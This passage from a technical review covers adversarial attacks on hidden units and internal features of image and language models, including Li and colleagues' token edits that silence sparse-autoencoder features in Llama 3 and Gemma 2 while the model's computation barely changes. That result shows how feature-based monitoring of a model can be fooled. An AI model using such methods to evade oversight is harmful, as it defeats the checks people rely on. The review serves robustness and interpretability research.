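Here s is the network's class scores and m is the correct class's lead. The small classifier's scores and lead are s′ and m′, and β sets the balance between the network's part and the small classifier's part. Dividing by the lead puts the correct class exactly 1 ahead in each part, which prevents the vanishing gradients that overconfident networks can cause. The attack changes the pixels to raise the cross-entropy loss on z, using momentum and shrinking steps, and tries several values of β. Once the picture fools the small classifier, the attack uses only the network's scores.

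Yu and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 defences, including TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. The table gives accuracy under attack for TRADES and three defences that did much worse.

| Defence | Reported by its creators | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.5% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
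| Neural level sets | 79.7% | 79.8% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.7% | 78.7% | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.7% | 77.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

LAFEAT lowered the TRADES network's accuracy by 3.5 points from the reported figure, but AutoAttack had already found nearly all of that drop without using hidden layers. The remaining 0.14 points are 14 of the 10,000 test pictures. PGD badly overestimated the robustness of the three weaker defences, and AutoAttack again exposed most of the overestimate using only the networks' outputs.

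A direct comparison on a network trained with PGD also suggests that the hidden layer added little. The network classified 47.06% of pictures correctly under PGD, 41.21% under LAFEAT without the hidden layer, and 41.05% under the full LAFEAT attack. Most of the improvement therefore came from the better loss and step sizes. Across 14 defences, however, adding the hidden layer lowered accuracy more than any of the other three improvements did. Several of those defences were weak, and an attack through a hidden layer may avoid whatever was disrupting their output gradients.

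The clearest benefit of using the hidden layer in an attack may be speed. Against TRADES, LAFEAT did better in 15 steps than AutoAttack's strongest component did with 100 steps and ten restarts.

The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that an output-based test can fail badly if it uses a weak loss, and that a hidden layer offers another way to check the test. They give less support to Yu and colleagues' broader conclusion that evaluators can no longer treat a network as a single unit. Training the hidden layers to resist attack as well raised accuracy by only 0.2 points under LAFEAT, but by 4 points on clean pictures.

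### Where evaluation stands in 2025 and 2026

k-WTA was one of thirteen published defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and the creators of nearly all of them had tried some form of adaptive attack. No single method worked on every defence, so the researchers argued that evaluators have to design attacks for each one. Their approach to detectors of adversarial examples is a relative of Sabour and colleagues' attack. One detector flagged pictures whose scores reacted unusually to noise, and its creators reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made each attacked picture imitate the class scores of a clean picture from another class, and averaged over the noise while doing so. The detector then caught none.

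The cases of masked gradients from 2025 and 2026 described earlier show that weak tests are still a problem. AutoAttack remains a standard test and includes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, but it does not adapt to the defence. Kulkarni and Weng's gain on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 was 4.9 points under AutoAttack but 3.0 under their own adaptive tests.

Of the three defences, only Kulkarni and Weng's has kept a gain under a serious set of adaptive attacks, and they chose those attacks themselves. The gain is small compared with the protection the networks already had from adversarial training. None of the nine attacks targeted hidden units. A stricter test would add LAFEAT, or an attack that raises the activity of the rival class's units in the layer the defence masks.

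## Turning off features in language models (2025 and 2026)

The attacks and defences described so far mostly work on a network's own hidden units. In a language model, a single unit is often a poor target because it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore often convert a layer's activations into a longer list of features, each meant to stand for one thing. They can then test how easily a small change to the text turns a feature off.

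### More features than units

A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French. Networks seem to represent many features as directions, which are fixed patterns of activation across a layer's units. A layer with n units can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but a large layer can have vastly more that are almost at right angles. Using these directions to store more features than there are units is called superposition.

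In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two units. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon shows why silencing one unit works badly. Suppose the first three directions are (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95) and (−0.81, 0.59). A feature's reading is the sum of each activation times the matching number in the feature's direction. If only the second feature is present, with strength 1, the activations are (0.31, 0.95). The second feature reads 1, but the first and third each read 0.31 although they are absent. The network can filter out most of this error, called interference, with a negative bias and a ReLU, as long as few features are present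 at once.

If the attacker sets the first unit to zero, the targeted second feature falls only from 1 to 0.90, while the third feature, which is absent and unrelated to the target, rises from 0.31 to 0.56.

Units can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off unit and four equally common inputs, each requiring a different prediction. The loss is about 0.8 if the unit responds to one input and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training favours a unit that responds to two.

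### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It converts the list of activations h into a longer list of features z, then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = φ(W₁ · h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂ · z + b₂

The function φ sets most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the biases b₁ and b₂ so that ĥ is close to h while few features are active. Some versions penalise the total activity of the features, and others keep only the k largest values. Bricken and colleagues converted 512 units into 4,096 features in their main example and into as many as 131,072 in others.

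Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that partly suppressing SAE features gave more precise control over a concept than partly suppressing the model's own units. But some features, typically ones that are rarely active, do not recur when researchers retrain the autoencoder from another random start, according to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026).

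When an attacker silences a ReLU unit, the next layer receives a zero. The language model runs without the sparse autoencoder (SAE), however, so none of its layers receive the SAE's feature activations z. A change to the text can therefore turn off an SAE feature without necessarily changing much of what the model computes.

### Changing one token

In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how well SAE features withstand small changes to a text. Their main tests used layer 20 of Llama 3 8B and layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, two open-weight language models from 2024, with about 131,000 features for each. The texts were 100 pairs of sentences written by ChatGPT, one about the arts and one about science, and 300 pairs of news headlines from different categories. They added the words "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read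 the features at the end, where the model's activations should reflect the topic.

The small numerical steps used on images do not work on text, because text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the smallest edit changes or adds a whole token. A gradient can suggest which edits might help, but it describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The researcher therefore has to try candidate edits and measure their effects. This search can miss an edit that works, and Li and colleagues expect that more computing power would raise their success rates.

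In one test, which resembles the four-step procedure for images, the attacker tries to turn off each of the ten features most active on a text, either by replacing one token or by adding a few at the end. In another, the targets are features that are active on the text but inactive, or nearly so, on an unrelated text. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded in each test on the arts and science sentences.

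| Model | Features chosen | One token replaced | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Most active on the text | 34.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Active here, least active on an unrelated text | 86.4% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Most active on the text | 32.6% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Active here, least active on an unrelated text | 84.8% | 82.3% |

The most active features were much harder to turn off. Li and colleagues suggest that some of them are active on almost every text. Such features resemble unit C in the small network, whose bias kept it highly active. A feature that is off on another text is a better target because at least one input is known to turn it off.

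Turning features on was harder. The search never activated the features with the lowest values on a text, probably because many of them never respond to anything. It activated features taken from an unrelated text in 56% to 63% of attempts.

### Changing the whole set of features

Li and colleagues also measured how much of the whole set of active features survives an edit:

overlap = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

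The overlap is the share of the k most active features before the edit that are still among the k most active after it, with k set to a typical number of active features. If k is 100 and 11 of the original features remain in the top 100, the overlap is 11%.

Adding a few tokens cut the overlap from 100% to 10.9% in Llama and 14.5% in Gemma. Replacing a single token cut it to 15.4% in Llama and 20.2% in Gemma. In one example from the news set, adding a Korean word to a headline about a Peruvian rebel leader in court left an overlap of 14%. Li and colleagues later extended the tests to five combinations of model and autoencoder and four datasets, and found similar trends.

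The overlap can fall sharply even though the most active features usually survive, because it gives weakly and strongly active features equal weight. Most of the features that dropped out were probably only weakly active.

Disrupting a text's features was easier than making them resemble those of an unrelated text. Adding tokens raised the overlap between the two texts' features from 32.4% to 56.5% in Llama and from 30.1% to 50.8% in Gemma.

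### The model itself changed little

If an edit changed the model's understanding of the text, the features should change too. To check whether edits did this, Li and colleagues had each model complete the phrase "The previous sentence is about" before and after successful attacks. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged that the two completions had the same topic in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, texts and type of edit. Its judgments matched human labels on 98 of 100 pairs.

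These figures partly reflect the design, because Li and colleagues used this check to decide how many tokens an attack could change. In one of the exceptions, an edit added the words "differential geometry" to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, and Gemma then described the sentence as being about differential geometry.

The published version of the study, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), makes the stronger claim that the attacks did not notably affect the language model's own activations. This is better evidence than matching topics, since two different internal states could lead to the same summary. An SAE feature can therefore go to zero while the model works almost as before, and someone watching that feature would wrongly conclude that the concept had disappeared. Li and colleagues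 warn that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring models unless researchers first find a way to reduce this noise.

### Features near the cutoff

A small change in the activations can have a large effect on the features because φ has a sharp cutoff. As in the k-WTA defence, a value just above the cutoff can drop to zero after a tiny change in its score, but here the drop affects only the autoencoder's output and not the model's later layers.

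Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect without an attacker in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, and reworded texts without changing their meaning. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% turned off after rewording, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

Rare features were the least likely to stay on after rewording. Features active on 0.5% to 5% of the recorded activations stayed on 64.5% of the time when the autoencoder kept 32 scores, and 49.7% of the time when it kept 128. Features active at least half the time stayed on in more than 95% of cases across the settings Huang and colleagues compared. Keeping more scores let the autoencoder rebuild the activations more accurately, but also put more features near the cutoff. Training the autoencoder to keep active features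 ranked above their closest competitors after rewording raised the rate at which rare features stayed on by 8.8 percentage points.

Rewording a sentence changes more than one token, and GPT-2 differs greatly from Llama and Gemma, so these rates do not carry over directly. They do suggest why Li and colleagues could disrupt so many features while the strongest ones were hard to disrupt. A highly active feature can be far above the cutoff, which makes it harder to turn off.

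### Depth and transfer

Deeper layers lost more of their features. In Llama, the overlap after adding tokens was 18.3% at layer 10, 10.9% at layer 20 and 6.8% at layer 30. In Gemma, it fell from 21.7% at layer 10 to 6.3% at layer 40. Li and colleagues suggest that small changes to a text can grow disproportionately as they pass through the model. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the model's activations changed little, unless the growth was small overall but still enough to move many features across the cutoff.

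Attacks found on one model also had some effect on the other. Edits found on Llama cut the feature overlap by 89.1% on Llama and 45.3% on Gemma. Single-token replacements found on Gemma cut it by 79.8% on Gemma and 40.9% on Llama. Some of the effect on the second model might occur with any out-of-place word. Li and colleagues did not test whether attacks on single features transfer, because the features of one autoencoder have no direct counterparts in another.

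### Side effects in image networks

Overlapping features may also help explain attacks that change a model's answer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (first posted in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) treat the last layer's weights for each class as that class's direction, so they don't need an autoencoder. If there are more classes than units, some directions must overlap, and moving the activations towards one class also changes the scores of others.

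For example, suppose a layer has two units and the class weights are (1, 0) for truck, (0, 1) for car, (0.4, −0.4) for horse and (−0.2, 0.6) for ship. An attacker who wants a truck labelled as a car moves the activations by (−0.5, 0.5). This lowers the truck score by 0.5 and raises the car score by 0.5, but it also lowers the horse score by 0.4 and raises the ship score by 0.4. Stevinson and colleagues observed the same kind of side effect in a real attack that changed the label from truck to car but also suppressed horse and raised ship.

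To test whether the overlaps predict these side effects, they calculated two numbers for each class c:

predicted shift = w_c · (w_target − w_source)

shift in the attack = ∇ₓ s_c · δ

w_c is the class's list of weights, s_c is its score, and δ is the change in the pixels. The first number depends only on the weights, and the second estimates how far the attack pushed the score. They then calculated the correlation between the two numbers across classes, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. They left out the source and target classes, whose shifts are bound to match.

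The networks were vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. PGD could change each pixel value by at most 2/255. The table gives the average correlations for layers of different widths.

| Pictures | 0.2 units per class | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
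| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The overlaps predicted the side effects better in narrower layers. However, part of the highest correlation follows from the geometry. The overlaps and the side effects are both calculated from the same class weights, so they match whenever the attack moves the layer's activations straight from the source class towards the target. The layer in the narrowest CIFAR-10 network has only two units, which leaves few other directions to move in. That network also classified only 58.7% of clean pictures correctly, against 89.3% for the one with ten units. The CIFAR-100 results are more informative because even the narrowest layer there had 20 units.

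A network with a wide layer can behave as if that layer were narrow. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with 384 units in the layer before the class scores and varied the weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. As weight decay increased, the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

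These correlations describe the pattern of successful attacks but don't measure how easily attacks succeed. To study this, Stevinson and colleagues used a simpler artificial task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. When the network had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When they kept the number of units fixed and added classes, the network became less robust. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable for other reasons.

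Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reached a similar result with small networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. More superposition generally made these networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They attribute the vulnerability to small interferences adding up. If 200 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target by 1. With overlaps of -0.1, the same changes would lower the target by 1, so an attacker can suppress a strong feature by slightly raising many weak ones.

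Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in a full-size image network, so they trained autoencoders on activations from several versions of ResNet-18. Activations from the more robust versions were easier to reconstruct with the same number of active features. This suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition in ResNet-18 too, but it does not show that reducing superposition would make the network more robust.

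## Removing the largest activations (2026): what the most active units do in modern networks

In many large networks, a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. An attacker who ranks units by activation size would choose these first on almost every input. Experiments that set them to zero show that a network can depend on them heavily, even though they usually carry little information about the particular input.

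### A few enormous values

A transformer, the design behind most language models and many image networks, splits its input into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds its output to the list, so a large value stays there until a later layer cancels it. Here, each number counts as one activation, and "large" means far from zero because activations can be negative.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produced about 40,000 activations per layer, of which at most four were massive. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2. The massive activations always occurred at the same two positions in a token's list of activations, and only for the first token and the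 first full stop or line break. They appeared in the second layer and kept nearly the same values until the 30th.

The largest activations also varied little between texts. Over 100 texts, the largest one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the average. For a median-sized activation, the standard deviation was larger than the average.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues then edited the massive activations while the model ran. Setting them to zero in one layer cut LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average over many texts left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no damage. The massive activations therefore work much like a unit's bias. Later layers depend on their roughly constant value, but the small variations from text to text hardly matter.

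Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on more models and found that zeroing massive activations does not always damage a model. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
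| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break, so even among massive activations, size is a poor guide to how much a network depends on a value.

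### Why the text hardly affects them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values to one or two early layers that act as amplifiers. In the places where massive activations appear, such a layer's output is roughly

λ · (s · h)²

where h is the token's list of activations after rescaling, s is a fixed direction and λ is a large constant. Most tokens have almost nothing in common with s, so the output is small. The first token nearly always matches it. Other tokens take in information from the tokens before them, but the first has none before it, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. That transformation turns it towards s. In seven models, at least 98% of all vocabulary items produced massive activations when they came first.

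The next step removes most of what was specific to the token. Before each layer, the model divides a token's list by the list's length. Suppose two tokens have the lists (2,000, −1,000, 1, 3) and (2,000, −1,000, −2, 1). Dividing each by its length of about 2,236 gives (0.894, −0.447, 0.0004, 0.0013) and (0.894, −0.447, −0.0009, 0.0004), so the next layer receives almost the same input for both tokens.

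A person who controls the text can still affect some massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, leaving out all full stops and line breaks prevents the massive activations that would have appeared on those tokens. Repeating a word many times creates more of them, because the repeated tokens develop the same very large activations as a first token, according to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025). But every text has a first token, and changing which word comes first almost never removes the massive activations there.

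Networks can also work without these values. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained several language models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. The standard design had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Rescaling each layer's output as well as its input cut the largest activation to 520 and slightly improved the perplexity, to 9.8.

### How a large value can simplify a network

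*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, by Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), proposes that massive activations make a network harder to attack. The argument starts from the regions Yu and Gao described, within which a ReLU network is exactly linear. A small change to the input that stays within one region switches no unit on or off, so the network's response stays predictable.

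Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, introduced a way to estimate how many boundaries lie near an input:

1. Choose several random directions at right angles to each other, and take a point a short distance from the input along each direction and its opposite.
2. Run all these points through the network.
3. Count the units whose weighted sum is positive for some of the points and negative for others.

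The count is the local complexity. Each counted unit has a boundary that runs between the points, so a low count means the input lies well inside a region.

Humayun and colleagues tracked this number during very long training runs without adversarial training and found that it typically fell, rose and fell again. During the last fall, the boundaries moved away from the training data and gathered near the border between classes, and the networks became more robust. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist PGD after about 10,000 training steps, and after 200,000 steps its accuracy under attack nearly matched its ordinary accuracy. The effect did not appear in networks with batch normalisation, a rescaling step that standard ResNets use.

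Fahradyan and colleagues argue that massive activations cause this movement of the boundaries. In one layer, a unit's boundary is the set of inputs for which w · x + b = 0. The distance from the layer's input x to this boundary is

distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. If one entry of x is enormous and the unit gives it a reasonable weight, w · x is far from zero and so is the distance.

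For example, a unit might have a bias of 0 and the weight vector (0.5, 1, −1), whose length is 1.5. On the input (0, 0.4, 0.7), its weighted sum is −0.3, so the unit is off and the boundary is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2 away. Raising the second entry by 0.2 and lowering the third by 0.2 brings the sum to 0.1 and switches the unit on.

If the first entry is 60 instead of 0, the sum is 30 − 0.3 = 29.7, and the boundary is 19.8 away. The same change to the other two entries raises the sum to 30.1, so the unit stays on. A unit with a weight of −0.5 on the first entry would be off and about as far from the boundary.

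The large entry does not move the input farther from a unit's boundary if the unit gives that entry almost no weight. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the sum is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and the boundary is only about 0.21 away. The proof by Fahradyan and colleagues therefore assumes that every unit gives the massive activation enough weight compared with its other weights.

The result for a whole network requires a much larger activation, because each layer can magnify a small change. If each layer can at most double the change, the change may be 128 times as large after seven layers, so the massive activation has to keep the eighth layer's units correspondingly farther from their boundaries. The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer adds its output to its input, but not attention or rescaling.

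The argument can still hold after rescaling. Dividing the list by its length shrinks the massive activation and small changes in the other entries by the same factor, so the unit in the example would stay on. A more basic gap is that a linear function can also be easy to attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed in their argument about weighted sums. Being far from the boundaries makes the network's response simpler, but it protects the label only if that response is also weak enough.

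### The suppression experiment

Fahradyan and colleagues tested the causal claim by setting the largest activations to zero in three trained networks and comparing the effect with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. The networks were ViT Tiny, a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10; a small GPT language model trained on Shakespeare; and Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. They attacked the image pixels for ViT Tiny and the token embeddings for the language models. Token embeddings are the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its tokens.

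Because zeroing lowers accuracy, they also measured the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

| Network | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Unchanged under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| ViT Tiny | Largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
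| GPT | Largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| GPT | Random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Zeroing the largest activations raised local complexity and made predictions easier to change in all three networks, as the account predicts. The effect was strongest in the GPT. In Pythia, the attack changed more than 93% of predictions before any zeroing, so there was little room for an increase.

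The random control is weak, however, because a randomly chosen activation is usually small, so setting it to zero changes almost nothing. Zeroing the largest activations also seriously reduced accuracy, and a less accurate network may be less certain of its predictions and so easier to fool, regardless of how its decision boundaries change. A stricter control would reduce accuracy by the same amount in some other way and test whether the predictions became just as easy to change.

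The attacks were also mild. In the main ViT Tiny tests, the perturbation budget was 0.0025, about a twelfth of the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10. Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack but ran its gradient-based parts for only ten steps. For the language models, they left out its gradient-free part, which makes masked gradients harder to rule out in those models.

The account also fits some models better than others. In the GPT and Pythia models, every token has massive activations, so the argument can apply to each prediction. In LLaMA2-7B, only one or two tokens have them, and the boundaries near the other tokens should be unaffected. Fahradyan and colleagues do not establish whether models like LLaMA2-7B become robust in the same way.

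The experimenters edited the activations inside the network, which is the main limit on applying their results to an attack on hidden units. Their attacks through the input were all output-based, and none tried to lower the massive activations.

### Reaching massive activations through the pixels

In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) used the input to attack massive activations in vision-language models, which turn a picture into tokens and pass them to a language model. Ten of the 25 models formed massive activations on image tokens, for between 1.7% and 100% of pictures depending on the model. Unlike the massive activations on the first text token, these depend on the picture and can appear on different tokens.

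The attack uses PGD to raise or lower

J = c + min(v, 2,000) / 1,000

Here c is the highest cosine similarity between any image token and the direction that triggers the amplifying layer, and v is the largest value that the layer writes in the place where massive activations appear. The attack uses smoothed versions of both maximums so the gradient reaches more than one token. It includes the first term because v gives little guidance until a token is close to triggering the layer.

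With changes of at most 1/255, the smallest that an ordinary image file can store, the attack removed the massive activations in nine of the ten models on 95% to 100% of the pictures that produced them. In the eight models where some pictures produced no massive activations, it created them on 53% to 100% of those pictures. The models' answers to yes-or-no questions about the pictures stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts. In one case, the model still answered "cheese" after its largest activation rose from 204 to 19,628 times the median.

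Some models needed many steps. In Pixtral-12B, 60 steps at this budget removed the massive activations on 80% of pictures, and up to 600 steps of the same size removed them on all pictures. Molmo2-8B was the hardest to attack. With a budget of 2/255, the attack never succeeded in 60 steps, but it succeeded on 35% of pictures with up to 600 steps of half the size.

An attacker can therefore suppress the largest activations on image tokens almost completely and still fail to change the answer. This is direct evidence that an activation's size can be a poor guide to its importance. The answer may survive because the attack leaves in place the massive activations on the first text token, on which the language model may rely more. The attack's budget was also tiny. An output-based attack with the same budget would show how easy the answers were to change.

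The image-token activations sometimes matter. When Ngnawé and colleagues edited eight models to prevent them, 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no answers stayed the same. But Pixtral-12B wrote the same caption as before for only 13% of pictures, compared with 63% when they removed a random direction instead.

### What this means for ranking units by size

An attacker who ranks units by activation in one of these networks would pick massive activations nearly every time. On the first token of a text, they resemble unit C in the small network. Objectives that scale with activation make the problem worse. FDA, for example, would push down a unit with an activation of 2,622 about 1,300 times as hard as one with an activation of 2.

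The suppression bound derived earlier, activation times weight difference, is also misleading for such units because it assumes that the attacker can bring the activation down to zero. If the input can move a massive activation only within its usual range, the effect on the output would probably be negligible, judging by the test that fixed these values at their average. But an adversarial input might push a value outside that range, as adversarial inputs do for image tokens.

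A simple correction is to rank units by how many standard deviations each one's activation is from its own average, much as Suri's code does when it adjusts its sensitivity scores. In LLaMA2-7B, an activation of 2,622 is about 0.5 standard deviations above its average of 2,557. For a unit with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, an activation of 1.4 is 4 standard deviations above average, so it is more likely to reflect something in the text. This ranking still doesn't account for how later layers use the unit.

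Large activations are informative in some networks. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, Fahradyan and colleagues found that the largest activations occurred in the same places for pictures of the same digit and in different places for different digits. Ranking units by activation size might therefore work in that network.

Their account also suggests a different use for suppression, as the first step of an attack. If massive activations keep an input away from the boundaries, an attacker could first change the input to lower these activations, then run an output-based attack on the less stable network. The tests on vision-language models covered only the first step.
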